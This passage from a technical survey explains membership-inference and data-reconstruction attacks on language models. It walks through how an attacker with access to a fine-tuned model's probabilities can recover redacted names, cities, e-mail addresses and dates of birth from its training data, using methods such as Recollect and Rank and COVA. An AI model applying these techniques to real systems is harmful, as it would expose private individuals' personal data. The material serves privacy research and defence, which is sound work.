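The test found more of the news summaries when it used more neighbours. It found 2.98% with five neighbours, fewer than the loss alone, 6.65% with 25 and 8.19% with 50. Going from 50 to 100 added little. Changing two words per neighbour instead of one halved the rate to 4.09%. Training GPT-2 with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record, reduced the rate to 1.52% even at a fairly weak setting, an epsilon of 10.

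### Close to chance on pretrained models

These results come from a small model fine-tuned on a small dataset. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran the neighbourhood test and four others on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. These models had only been through pretraining, the initial training on a huge general collection of text. Their training data, the Pile, is public and comes with a separate test set. The researchers took members from the training set and non-members from the test set, usually 1,000 of each per type of text, and named the benchmark MIMIR.

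The neighbourhood test's AUC was between 0.465 and 0.520 on all texts except code from GitHub. No other test exceeded 0.6 on these texts, and the best test overall was a comparison with a reference model.

Duan and colleagues altered 5% of the tokens in texts of up to 200 words, which can change ten or more words per neighbour. Mattern and colleagues had found that one change works best, so the settings from Mattern's paper might have done somewhat better. But the settings can't explain the whole failure, because the tests that use no neighbours also performed close to chance.

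Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the failure. The first is that developers usually train large models for only about one pass through an enormous dataset, so a single text leaves little trace. In a series of models trained on the same total amount of text but with different amounts of repetition, the tests' success rose steadily with the number of passes.

The second reason is that non-members are often partly in the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members occurred somewhere in the training set. For GitHub the figure was 76.9%, since code is full of copyright notices and standard phrases.

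A further experiment, by Duan and colleagues, casts doubt on the idea that neighbours are as natural as the original. They replaced 5% of the tokens in member texts with BERT's suggestions and applied the loss test. At a threshold that flagged 5% of real non-members, the test flagged only 0.8% of the altered arXiv papers and 0.5% of the altered Wikipedia articles. Low losses were therefore rarer among the altered members than among texts the target had never seen, which suggests that the substitutions themselves raise the loss. The threshold γ can correct for this increase if it is the same for every text, but not if it varies. The experiment also suggests that membership tests would usually classify a lightly reworded private document as a non-member, even though it can still disclose the original's contents.

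### When members and non-members differ in other ways

Earlier papers reported AUCs above 0.7 on pretrained models. Duan and colleagues suspected that some of these tests were picking up other differences between members and non-members. To check, they kept the old Wikipedia articles as members but took non-members from articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For the largest model, the neighbourhood test's AUC rose from 0.520 to 0.626, and the reference-model test's from 0.579 to 0.796.

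New topics and vocabulary make later articles harder for the model to predict, whether or not it has memorised the older ones. Thresholds chosen using the later articles are also misleading. A loss threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of them wrongly flagged 9.8% of non-members from the original period.

The same thing happened when Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training set. This filter selects unusual texts, and the neighbourhood test's AUC on medical papers rose from 0.497 to 0.737. A milder version, applied to all the data, probably also explains the GitHub exception, because it left mainly unusual code among the non-members.

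WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, has the date problem by design because its members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and its non-members are from after the start of 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier by Das, Zhang and Tramèr that only counts words and doesn't use the target model. The classifier identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

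Wang and colleagues criticise MIMIR as well, because it removes non-members that overlap with the training set without treating the members in the same way, which makes the two groups different. On some of its splits, word counts alone can tell the groups apart with an AUC of up to 0.86. This flaw would tend to make membership tests look better than they are, so it doesn't undermine the finding that most of them failed.

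*CheckMIABench* avoids the problem by using a copy of the model saved partway through training, counting texts used before that point as members and texts used after it as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the training data, the two groups differ only by chance, and classifiers without access to the model scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six membership tests on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance. The neighbourhood test was not among the six, so its performance on this benchmark is unknown.

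The neighbourhood test appears in the 2026 comparison by Niu and colleagues, but on the older benchmarks. On WikiMIA, its average AUC over four models was 0.667, 0.641 and 0.693 for texts of 32, 64 and 128 tokens, compared with 0.650, 0.614 and 0.671 for the loss alone. ReCaLL, which measures how the text's logprob changes when known non-members precede it, scored about 0.85 at each length. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the neighbourhood test found between 10.9% and 18.5% of members, far fewer than the word-counting classifier did.

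For MIMIR, Niu and colleagues used the version with the strict seven-word filter, which Duan and colleagues had explicitly not recommended as a benchmark. On the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the neighbourhood test averaged 0.697, while the loss alone averaged 0.744. The test with BERT's neighbours therefore did slightly better than the loss alone on one benchmark and worse on the other. On both benchmarks, a test can also raise its score by detecting differences other than membership.

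### Stronger tests and fine-tuned models

A weak test can fail to detect what a model has memorised. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that attacks which train their own reference models can succeed on pretrained language models, while attacks that need less compute often do no better than guessing. Pretraining many reference models takes so much compute that Wang and colleagues could not include such an attack in their benchmark, and few outsiders could run one either.

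Fine-tuned models are much easier to attack because their datasets are smaller and training often repeats them several times. An attacker who knows which public model the developer started from can also use it as a reference model. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at positions where the target's top prediction is wrong. They measure how the correct token's logprob changes from the original public model to the target, then divide the total of the increases by the total of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

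On GPT-2 fine-tuned with Wikipedia text, this method identified 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, with one run of each model instead of 101 runs of the target. Mattern and colleagues' neighbourhood test identified 2.32% on Wikipedia, but they fine-tuned on ten times as many texts, so the figures are not directly comparable. In their experiments, the original GPT-2 was a poor reference model on Wikipedia, identifying only 1.21% of members. That figure came from comparing whole texts, and Ilić and colleagues' results suggest that much of the useful information is in individual tokens.

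*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) calls a reference model essential. Its attack averaged an AUC of 0.826 across six datasets, while tests without a reference model scored near 0.6.

In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) test whether a text was used in fine-tuning by placing related text in front of it and measuring how much its logprob improves. The logprob improves less for texts used in fine-tuning, because the model has already learned most of what the added text could contribute. The added text can be similar public material or a copy of the text itself, altered by masking or generation. On the medical dataset HealthcareMagic, the method reached an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.847 for ReCaLL.

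The risk also depends on how the developer fine-tunes. Ilić and colleagues tested GPT-2 after fine-tuning it in two ways on the same news articles. When all of the model's weights were updated, their test identified 82.6% of the training articles at a false-positive rate of 1%. It identified 1.5% with LoRA, a common method that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

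## Reconstructing redacted names from a fine-tuned GPT-2

Reconstruction is harder than membership inference because the name the attacker wants is missing from the text. Lukas and colleagues tested reconstruction on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, e-mails from the energy company Enron, and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers.

### What the attacker starts with

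The attacker has probability access to the target and a redacted copy of a sentence from the fine-tuning data. This could happen if a hospital shared scrubbed patient letters with researchers and also offered a writing assistant trained on the originals.

Write the original sentence as S₀ C S₁, where C is the missing name. The attacker looks for the name that makes the whole sentence most likely under the target:

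Ĉ = argmax p(S₀ C S₁)

By the gap-filling identity, this is also the most likely name given the text on both sides. The attacker cannot score every possible name, so the attack uses the target itself to generate a list of candidate names. Redaction also usually removes more than one item, so S₀ and S₁ have gaps of their own. The target was trained on complete sentences, so its probabilities for a text full of mask symbols mean little. The attack therefore uses RoBERTa to fill the other gaps.

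### From a redacted sentence to a name

A simplified version of the paper's example, which has two masked names, might read "A murder was committed by ___ and ___ in a bar close to the Rhine." The table shows each step of an attack to recover the second name, using invented results.

| Step | Carried out by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the other gap | RoBERTa | "A murder was committed by John and ___ in a bar close to the Rhine." |
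| Continue the text after "A murder was committed by John and" | Target | "Erik Weber after a fight", "his brother", "Anna Klein on Sunday" |
| Pick out the names | Entity tagger | Erik Weber, Anna Klein |
| Insert each name and score the whole sentence | Target | Perplexity of 24 with Erik Weber, 30 with Anna Klein |

The attack returns Erik Weber because his name gives the sentence the lowest perplexity. If both versions have 17 tokens, the one with Weber is about 44 times as probable ((30/24)¹⁷ ≈ 44).

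RoBERTa never suggests candidates for the name that the attacker wants. It only supplies "John", which has to be plausible but not correct, so its top prediction is enough. The candidates come from the target model, which was fine-tuned on the original sentence and so may give Weber's name an unusually high probability in this context. The entity tagger, a program that marks names, places and similar items in a text, discards continuations such as "his brother".

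When there are several other gaps, RoBERTa fills them from left to right and keeps its top prediction each time. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the context for later predictions. RoBERTa's one-token placeholders are also usually too short for a full name.

The effect of a bad guess depends on its position. In the example, "John" comes before the gap the attacker wants to fill, so it affects both the names the target generates and their scores. If the attacker wanted the first name, the target would continue the text after "A murder was committed by", and RoBERTa's guess for the second name would affect only the scores.

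A bad guess can even change the winner. If b is the filler for the other gap, the correct score for a candidate c adds up every possibility for b:

p(c | rest of the sentence) ∝ Σ p(sentence with b and c)

The attack replaces this sum with the single term for RoBERTa's top prediction. Suppose the original names were Dieter and Erik Weber, and the target assigns these relative probabilities to four versions of the sentence:

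| First gap | Erik Weber in the second gap | Anna Klein in the second gap |
|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 |
| Dieter | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 4 |

Weber clearly has the highest total score, but the attack picks Klein when "John" is fixed in the first gap. An attacker could reduce this problem by trying RoBERTa's ten most likely fillers for the first gap and adding up the scores, which would take ten times as much computation.

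### Guessing from the prefix alone

The paper compares its attack with an older one that needs only the model's top prediction for each token, not its probabilities. *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (Inan, Ramadan and colleagues, 2021) considers e-mail programs that suggest the next few words and insert them when the user presses Tab. In its TAB attack, the outsider types the beginning of a private sentence and accepts whatever the model suggests.

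Inan and colleagues designed their method for developers to use before releasing a model. They feed the model each training text, collect every sequence of tokens it predicts correctly in a row, and keep the sequences that occur in only one user's texts. In one test, a small recurrent network trained on Reddit posts reproduced 3,757 such sequences. Of these, 759 were longer than nine tokens, and most of those were standard messages that bots had posted at least 50 times.

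A second test showed that a correct prediction doesn't prove that the model memorised anything. An 82-million-parameter GPT-2-type model, fine-tuned on 1.5 million Reddit posts, reproduced 333,099 fragments that each appeared in only one user's texts. The public version, which had not been fine-tuned on the posts, reproduced 115,920. Many fragments are unique only because the tokenizer splits words into pieces, and models of this type are good at copying words that appeared earlier in the text.

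To correct for this, Inan and colleagues divide a fragment's perplexity under a public model by its perplexity under the private one. A fragment with a perplexity of 200 under the public model and 2 under the private one has a ratio of 100 and looks like a leak. They filter out a fragment with perplexities of 3 and 2, because the public model predicts it nearly as well as the private one does.

Lukas and colleagues reconstruct names with the TAB attack, which gives the target model the text before the redacted name and takes the model's top continuation as the guess.

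### Results on undefended models

The table gives the share of names that each attack reconstructed exactly. The newer attack used 64 candidates per name, and the models had no privacy protection.

| Data | Target | TAB | Lukas and colleagues' attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | GPT-2 Large | 5.81% | 18.27% | 3.1 |
| Enron e-mails | GPT-2 XL | 2.19% | 15.25% | 7.0 |

The ratio for Enron is a little lower than the factor of "at least 7.5" that the paper gives in its text.

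The paper also says that larger models always leak more, but in its own results on the court cases, the attack recovered fewer names from GPT-2 XL than from GPT-2 Large, even though XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, roughly twice as many. Memorisation also depends on how often a name occurs and how long the developer trains the model, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model leaks. The accuracy figures don't show which of these factors caused the lower recovery from GPT-2 XL.

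An attacker who used this method on 100 redacted names from court cases would get up to 100 answers. About 18 would be right, but the attack doesn't show which. A large gap in perplexity between the best and second-best candidates might help identify them, because a memorised name should have a much lower perplexity than the other candidates. But a common name can also produce a large gap when the true name isn't on the list.

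Unlike TAB, the newer attack considers many names and uses the text after the gap. Each change depends on the other. A long list of names helps little if the attacker then picks the one most likely to follow the prefix, because that will often be TAB's guess again. This may still do somewhat better than TAB, whose top continuation sometimes isn't a name. The text after the gap can only help the attacker choose between names already on the list.

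### Names that never reach the list

An attack of this kind can fail because the true name isn't among the candidates or because another candidate gets a better score. Its accuracy is therefore the product of two rates:

accuracy = coverage × ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is how often the attack picks the true name when that name is on the list. Lukas and colleagues report a ranking accuracy of about 70% for the Enron e-mails. An overall accuracy of 15.25% then implies a coverage of 0.1525/0.70, or about 22%.

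The 22% coverage is a rough estimate, because the paper does not say which size of GPT-2 the 70% ranking accuracy refers to. Coverage would be 25% if GPT-2 XL's ranking accuracy were 60%, and 19% if it were 80%. In all three cases, most failures happen because the correct name is not on the list to be ranked. At 22% coverage, about 78 of 100 redacted names are missing from the list, another seven are on it but rank below a wrong name, and the attack recovers 15.

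Better scoring alone could therefore raise the accuracy on Enron to about 22% at most. Better coverage could raise it further, though probably not to 70%. The names now on the list are those to which the target assigns a fairly high probability after the prefix, and they are probably also the easiest to rank. The missing names may be harder to rank even once they are on the list.

The main reason for the low coverage is that the target proposes names after reading only the text before the gap. In the first section's invented example, Liverpool has a probability of just 0.002 after "John Doe lives in" but becomes a strong candidate once ", England" is taken into account. The chance that a filler with probability p appears at least once in n independent continuations is

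1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Liverpool has a 12% chance of appearing in 64 continuations. Paris, with a probability of 0.04, has a 93% chance, even though ", England" practically rules it out. Generating more text helps only slowly, since Liverpool would need about 1,150 continuations to have a 90% chance of appearing.

Names at the beginning of a sentence are even harder to reconstruct. In "___ lives in Liverpool and breeds herons", all the useful information follows the gap, so the target has no context for predicting the name unless the attacker also has the preceding sentences.

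Top-k sampling makes the problem worse because it draws each token only from the k likeliest. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, identify insufficient candidate coverage as a limit of this method. In their comparison they set k to 40, following Lukas and colleagues. However many continuations the attacker generates with this setting, a surname split into four tokens can never appear if one of them ranks below 40th at its position, even though the complete name might have had the best score.

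Furukawa and Oprea give a similar example with dates. A method that discards unlikely beginnings early may drop "12/3" because "12/1" looks more likely, even though the complete date "12/31" is more likely than "12/11". The method then can't recover the right date, and a single wrong token makes an exact reconstruction fail.

RoBERTa could also propose candidates. This might work well for towns, but less well for the names of private individuals, which RoBERTa may never have seen. An attacker could add RoBERTa's suggestions to the target model's own. The longer list would cover at least as many true names, but it would also include more wrong names that might outscore the true ones.

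### Choosing from a given list

Lukas and colleagues also tested PII inference, in which the attacker starts with a list of candidate names that includes the right one, so coverage is no longer a problem. For instance, a former employee with the staff directory might want to know which colleague's name was redacted from a complaint. RoBERTa still fills the other gaps and the target model still scores the completed sentences, but the attack no longer needs to generate or tag names.

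On undefended models, this attack picked the right name in 70.11% of cases from 100 candidates and in 51.03% from 500. Random guessing would succeed in 1% and 0.2% of cases. (The 70.11% is a separate result from the roughly 70% ranking accuracy on Enron, where the target had generated the candidates itself.)

The success rate falls with a longer list because each added name is another chance for a wrong answer to score best. This also happens in ordinary reconstruction, but there a longer list improves coverage, the chance that the list contains the right name. In the two inference results, going from 100 to 500 names divides the ranking accuracy by 1.37. A reconstruction attack that lengthened its list by the same amount would therefore gain only if coverage rose by more than roughly 37%.

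Real lists may behave differently. Names from elsewhere often fit the sentence badly, for example when a pronoun later in the sentence shows that the person is a woman. The names the target generates already suit the beginning of the sentence, so each is likely to be harder to rule out. Still, the 22% coverage on Enron suggests that longer lists could improve the attack.

A staff directory can make the attack much more dangerous. Without a list of names, the attacker needs the target model to generate the right name from the prefix, which seems to happen about one time in five on Enron. With a list that is sure to include the name, the attacker only has to rank the candidates. The redacted text might help narrow the list, since a department or a date can rule out many employees.

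### Estimating how easily a name comes out

The paper also measures the risk for a particular name when the attacker has no redacted sentence at all. It defines a name's *extractability* as the probability that the target generates the name, averaged over the contexts that the target itself produces:

extractability(C) = Σ p(S) × p(C | S)

Here S runs over all possible beginnings of a text. This sum has far too many terms to compute, and counting how often the name appears in generated text works badly for rare names.

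Lukas and colleagues estimate the probability from many texts sampled from the target, even if the name never appears in them. They use the tagger to find places where the target generated a name, insert the name in question at each place, and record the probability the target assigns to it. The estimate is the average of these probabilities.

Suppose the target has generated three passages that contain a person's name, and John Doe isn't in any of them. Counting how often his name appears gives it a probability of zero. If the target assigns his name probabilities of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.003 in the three places, the average is about 0.001. At that rate, his name would appear about once in every thousand places where the target generates a name, but the probabilities from just three places are enough to show that the target could generate it.

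The average in this example also has a weakness, because almost all of it comes from one context. A model may assign John Doe's name a negligible probability in most contexts and a high one only after the opening of a particular letter. If the generated texts include nothing like that letter, the estimate will be far too low. Someone who has the redacted letter already has the right context, so a low extractability doesn't rule out a successful reconstruction.

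The estimate requires access to token probabilities, and each name must be scored separately, but an attacker or developer can reuse the generated texts for any number of names. A developer could score every name in the fine-tuning data and look more closely at those with the highest values.

### Which names count as leaks

The published accuracies exclude names that GPT-2 predicts correctly without fine-tuning, such as the name in the first section that could be read from a homepage address.

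The attack ranks names by their perplexity under the target model alone, without using this public version of GPT-2, so a common name can rank above the correct one just because it is common. An attacker who knows which public model the developer started from could correct for this by using it as a reference model.

Excluding names that the public GPT-2 already predicts makes the results a better measure of what the fine-tuning revealed, but it understates how much of a redacted document an attacker could fill in. Suppose the public GPT-2 predicts ten of 100 redacted names. An accuracy of 18.27% on the other 90 means about 16 more names. If the fine-tuned model still predicts the first ten, the attacker gets about 26 right. It matters little to the people named whether the attacker recovered their names from memorised training data or from an e-mail address left in the text.

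The exclusion also can't fully separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining. The Enron e-mails and the court cases are public, and Furukawa and Oprea warn that models may have seen such collections during pretraining. Fine-tuning would then partly reinforce what the model had already memorized. If the public model ranks the true name third and the fine-tuned model ranks it first, the name stays in the test and counts as a success, even though some of the information was already in the public model.

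Some of the recovered names may not be private. *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) discusses a different attack on cases from the same court, which recovered the name of J. Wołąsiewicz, an agent of the Polish government who appears in many cases. A model fine-tuned on such documents can easily learn the names of officials who appear repeatedly. If the public GPT-2 doesn't already predict such a name, the exclusion doesn't remove it, and the overall accuracy counts it the same as the name of an applicant who appears once.

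### Memorisation or weak redaction

Ochs and Habernal also object to the conclusion that redaction fails to protect the documents. The model in this attack had already memorised the names because it was fine-tuned on the unredacted text, so they argue that the attack's success demonstrates memorisation rather than a weakness in the redaction. They point out that the attack recovered none of the names when Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned the model on redacted text instead.

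This is a fair objection to treating the 18.27% as a failure rate for redaction in general. The result is little evidence of how well someone could guess the missing names without a model trained on the originals. The attack is meant for cases where such a model is available, and it shows that redacting a document may not be enough if the owner also gives outsiders access to one. In the hospital example, the scrubbed letters may be safe until the writing assistant goes online, because someone could then use the text around each redaction to recover the missing name from the assistant.

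The experiments are weaker evidence about larger models, because all the targets were versions of GPT-2, and even among these the trend with size reversed on the court cases. A larger public model would probably predict more of the redacted names without any fine-tuning, so the exclusion would remove more of them from the test. If its pretraining data included the Enron e-mails, the exclusion would remove names it had memorised from those e-mails, even though an outsider could still obtain them. Low accuracy on the remaining names could therefore mean that the model leaks little, or that it had learned most of the names before fine-tuning.

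Testing larger models properly requires personal data that they cannot have seen. Furukawa and Oprea create such data by adding invented personal details to medical and legal conversations, then fine-tune models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on it.

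## Reconstruction attacks on newer models

Newer language models can follow instructions, which gives an attacker another way to fill the gaps in a redacted text. In *R.R.*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) ask the target to write the text out again with nothing missing. Their attack, Recollect and Rank, doesn't need a masked model. COVA, the attack that Furukawa and Oprea tested on their synthetic data, doesn't need one either. It searches the target's next-token distributions for the details of a person whose name the attacker already knows.

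### Having the target rewrite the text

Like the 2023 attack by Lukas and colleagues, Recollect and Rank uses a redacted text from the fine-tuning data and access to the target's probabilities. The attacker puts the whole redacted text into a prompt, with instructions to repeat it and replace every placeholder. Placeholder labels such as PERSON-0 or DATE_TIME-1 give the type of the missing item and show when two gaps belong to the same person. Microsoft's Presidio, a program that detects personal data, then picks out the items of the right type from the rewritten text. Meng and colleagues repeat this 40 times for each missing item, at a fairly high temperature so that the copies differ.

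The prompt contains the text on both sides of each gap, and the target model processes all of it before starting the copy. When the copy reaches "John Doe lives in", the word "England" is already in the context. The attacker does this without retraining the model. If having "England" in the context raised the probability of "Liverpool" from 0.002 to 0.05, the chance of "Liverpool" appearing at least once in 40 attempts would rise from 8% to 87%.

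Meng and colleagues also asked the target directly for the best filler for a particular gap. This worked much worse, although the target again had the text on both sides of the gap. They suspect that models sometimes refuse such requests because of their safety training. A rewritten copy also resembles the fine-tuning text more closely than an answer to a question does, which may help the target reproduce what it has memorised.

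### Ranking candidates against the public base model

The attacker inserts each candidate into the gap and computes the target's loss from the candidate onwards. This partial loss leaves out the text before the gap, whose factor cancels in the gap-filling identity. The attacker then compares the target's partial loss with that of the public base model the developer fine-tuned. The 2023 attack's ranking lacked this reference model.

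For a candidate M, write L(M) for the target's partial loss and Lᵣ(M) for the base model's. The score is

C(M) = [L(M) − (Lᵣ(M) + b)] / (Lᵣ(M) + b) = L(M) / (Lᵣ(M) + b) − 1

and the candidate with the lowest score wins. The constant b controls how much the base model matters. At b = 0, the score is the relative change in loss from the base model to the target, so it favours names that fine-tuning made much likelier. As b grows, differences in Lᵣ matter less and less, and in the limit the ranking depends on the target's loss alone.

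In the following example, with invented losses, Erik Weber is the true name and John Smith is a common name that fits the sentence.

| Candidate | Target's loss | Base model's loss | Score at b = 0 | Score at b = 2 | Score at b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Weber | 2.4 | 3.6 | −0.333 | −0.571 | −0.824 |
| John Smith | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.214 | −0.542 | −0.828 |

Smith has a lower loss than Weber under the target model. But Smith was already likely under the base model, and fine-tuning reduced Weber's loss by a third, so Weber has the better score at b = 0 and b = 2. The two scores are equal at b = 6, and Smith's is better at any higher value.

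If one candidate beats another on both the target's loss and the ratio L/Lᵣ, it also beats it for every positive b. To see why, take candidates j and k with Lⱼ < Lₖ and Lⱼ/Lᵣⱼ < Lₖ/Lᵣₖ. Cross-multiplying the second inequality gives LⱼLᵣₖ < LₖLᵣⱼ. Adding b times the first gives

Lⱼ(Lᵣₖ + b) < Lₖ(Lᵣⱼ + b)

and dividing by both brackets gives the order of the scores. The choice of b therefore matters only when the two criteria disagree.

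The two criteria disagree fairly often. On one dataset with Llama 3.1 8B, one identified 1,627 items and the other 1,689, and both identified 1,495 of the same items. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have identified 1,821. (The paper's text attributes the lower number to the target's loss, but the percentages in its comparison of ranking rules fit the opposite.) The combined score identified 28.93%, or about 1,709 of 5,907 items, so it achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

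The results for the other ranking rules, averaged over four models and three datasets from the paper's table, show how little the calibration adds:

| Ranking rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target's loss over the whole text | 21.4% |
| Target's partial loss | 22.1% |
| Difference, L − Lᵣ | 14.6% |
| Ratio, b = 0 | 21.5% |
| Combined score with a value of b for each model | 22.3% |

Meng and colleagues set b to 2.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.5 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. For Phi-3.5 Mini, accuracy kept rising with b, so they dropped the base model. They suggest an attacker could find b with a public dataset. But the paper plots accuracy against b on the same datasets it uses for its results, so the average gain of a quarter of a point over partial loss may partly come from this tuning.

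The plain difference does surprisingly badly, given that membership tests often use it. One likely reason is that it favors very unlikely candidates. For example, a strange name whose loss falls from 7 to 4 has a difference of −3, so it ranks above a true name whose loss falls from 3 to 1.5, a difference of −1.5. The ratio ranks the true name first, at 0.50 against 0.57.

When the same missing item occurs in several places, the attack splits the text at each occurrence, scores each segment and adds the scores. It also scores different types of item independently. With 20 candidates for each of three types, this takes 60 scores instead of the 8,000 needed to score every combination, but it ignores how well the candidates for different gaps fit together.

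### A retest of the 2023 attack

Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the four models for three epochs on court cases, on Enron e-mails, and on 1,500 synthetic texts from a privacy competition at the NeurIPS conference. They then compared their attack with TAB, which takes the target's top continuation, and with a version of the 2023 attack. These are the results on the court cases:

| Target | TAB | 2023 attack, as retested | Recollect and Rank |
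|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.51% | 13.19% | 25.68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.20% | 6.91% | 14.79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.61% | 8.99% | 16.35% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 4.09% | 4.28% | 11.10% |

On GPT-2 Large, the 2023 attack recovered three times as many names from court cases as TAB. On the newer models, the two attacks do almost equally well on court cases, and also on the Enron e-mails, where they average 11.69% and 11.76%. The 2023 attack does better only on the synthetic texts, with 9.51% against 6.72%.

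Over all twelve combinations of model and dataset, TAB averages 8.9%, the retested 2023 attack 9.8% and Recollect and Rank 22.3%. Recollect and Rank's average is therefore 127% higher than the 2023 attack's, though the paper's text gives 122%. The text also gives an average of 25.73% on the synthetic data, but the table's figures average 25.99%. It calls direct questioning the weakest baseline, but on the synthetic data direct questioning averages 11.15%, more than TAB or the 2023 attack.

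The retest probably did not include the masked model. Meng and colleagues call the baseline P2P, for "Prefix, Presidio, and Perplexity", and describe it as repeated generation from the true prefix followed by ranking by perplexity. They do not mention masked filling, although they say that the baselines follow their original settings. If "true prefix" means the original text with every name intact, the retested attack had information that a real attacker lacks. If they cut the prefix at the last redaction, as they say TAB requires, it had less context than the original attack. Either way, the retest is poor evidence on whether RoBERTa's fillers help.

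The tests also differ in their targets and scoring. Lukas and colleagues counted exact matches for names and left out those that the public GPT-2 already predicted. Meng and colleagues included dates, places, organisations and other items, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the true item. The looser scoring may have helped TAB if its answers were longer continuations. The 2023 attack's advantage over TAB may therefore be smaller on newer models, or the retest may have measured something else.

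Meng and colleagues object that the masked model requires the attacker to know how many tokens the missing item has. In the 2023 attack, this is a problem only for the other gaps, because the target generates the candidates for the wanted name. The attack still works when a filler in another gap has the wrong length, though less reliably, and an attacker could also try two or three placeholders. The objection would be stronger against an attack that used the masked model to generate those candidates. Recollect and Rank avoids the problem because the target determines the length of every filler as it generates the text.

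### Why the new attack does better

Nearly all of the improvement comes from using candidates from the rewritten texts. Ranking by loss over the whole text gives the same order as ranking by perplexity, the 2023 rule. With this rule, these candidates give an average accuracy of 21.4%, compared with 9.8% for the retested attack. The partial loss and the base model together add less than a percentage point.

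The difference is explained by coverage, the number of true items that appear among the candidates. Meng and colleagues measured it with up to 50 queries per item. With continuations of the prefix, coverage levelled off after the first few queries because later queries mostly repeated the same names, while with rewritten texts it was still rising after 50. The levelling off also explains why the retested attack barely improved on TAB, since ranking helps little when the list of candidates rarely grows.

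Accuracy generally rose with more context. For court cases with Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about 23% for texts of 50 to 100 words to about 35% for texts of 150 to 200. The attack found places more easily than people's names. Meng and colleagues attribute this to there being fewer places than names, and to big cities such as New York being easy to guess.

Easy guesses make these figures hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how many items the base model could have filled in without fine-tuning. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that tests for memorised personal data should minimise cues in the prompt, like the homepage address in the first section. When they controlled for such cues, reconstruction succeeded much less often.

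### Synthetic patients and clients

Furukawa and Oprea dealt with this problem by inventing the personal data and also running every attack on the base model. They took medical and legal questions and their answers from Reddit and assigned each exchange to an invented person of matching age, sex and background. They then used Llama 3.3 70B to extend each exchange with requests involving personal details, such as finding a nearby hospital, drafting an e-mail to a doctor or preparing a court filing.

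The details appear in the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. This matters because standard supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on pairs of instructions and responses, computes the loss only on the responses. Each invented person appears in two or three conversations on average. Most e-mail addresses contain extra letters or digits, so they can't be worked out from the name alone.

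The attacker knows a person's name and wants their city, e-mail address or date of birth. In the weakest setting, the attacker has only the name, and the prompt is something like "The date of birth of John Doe is". In other settings, the attacker also has a summary of the person's symptoms or legal dispute, a few keywords, demographic details, or the redacted conversation. In the "in-distribution" setting, the attacker knows only what the training conversations look like, and the prompt imitates their format with a generic complaint such as a headache.

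Even with the redacted conversation, COVA uses only the text before the missing item, whereas Recollect and Rank also includes the text after it in its prompt.

### A search that keeps more candidates

COVA stands for coverage-aware decoding. Ordinary beam search, a common way to search for likely continuations, keeps a fixed number of unfinished strings after every token, so it can lose an answer with an unlikely beginning, like the date in the previous section. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) describes the same weakness in attacks that always take the top token. A model that has memorised almost all of a text may still rank the right token below first at a few positions.

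COVA searches as follows:

1. It takes every unfinished string in its pool and gets the target's distribution for the next token.
2. It extends each string with the k likeliest tokens or with the smallest set of tokens that reaches a total probability of p, whichever set is smaller.
3. It discards strings that break the format, such as impossible dates, and moves complete strings to a separate list.
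4. If 500 or more unfinished strings remain, it keeps the best 300.
5. It stops once it has enough complete strings and no unfinished one has a higher logprob than the worst of them.

The stopping rule is safe because each added token can only lower a string's total logprob. For cities, k is 50 for the first token and 10 for each later one. A four-token city can take about 1,000 queries because the pool may hold nearly 500 strings at each of the last two steps.

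Furukawa and Oprea compared COVA with beam search and with repeated sampling from the 40 most likely tokens. The table shows how often each method's 50 answers included the right one, for Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on the medical data.

| Attacker has | Item | Top-k sampling | Beam search | COVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted conversation | City | 9.10% | 16.50% | 23.48% |
| Redacted conversation | E-mail address | 6.24% | 17.77% | 19.93% |
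| Redacted conversation | Date of birth | 0.25% | 1.31% | 2.47% |
| Name only | City | 8.60% | 6.85% | 15.74% |
| Name only | E-mail address | 4.03% | 10.07% | 15.85% |
| Name only | Date of birth | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.19% |

These rates are far higher than an attacker would get with a single answer. COVA's first five answers included the right city 3.74% of the time with the redacted conversation and 2.48% with the name alone. For e-mail addresses with the redacted conversation, beam search's first five answers included the right one slightly more often than COVA's (7.90% against 7.30%).

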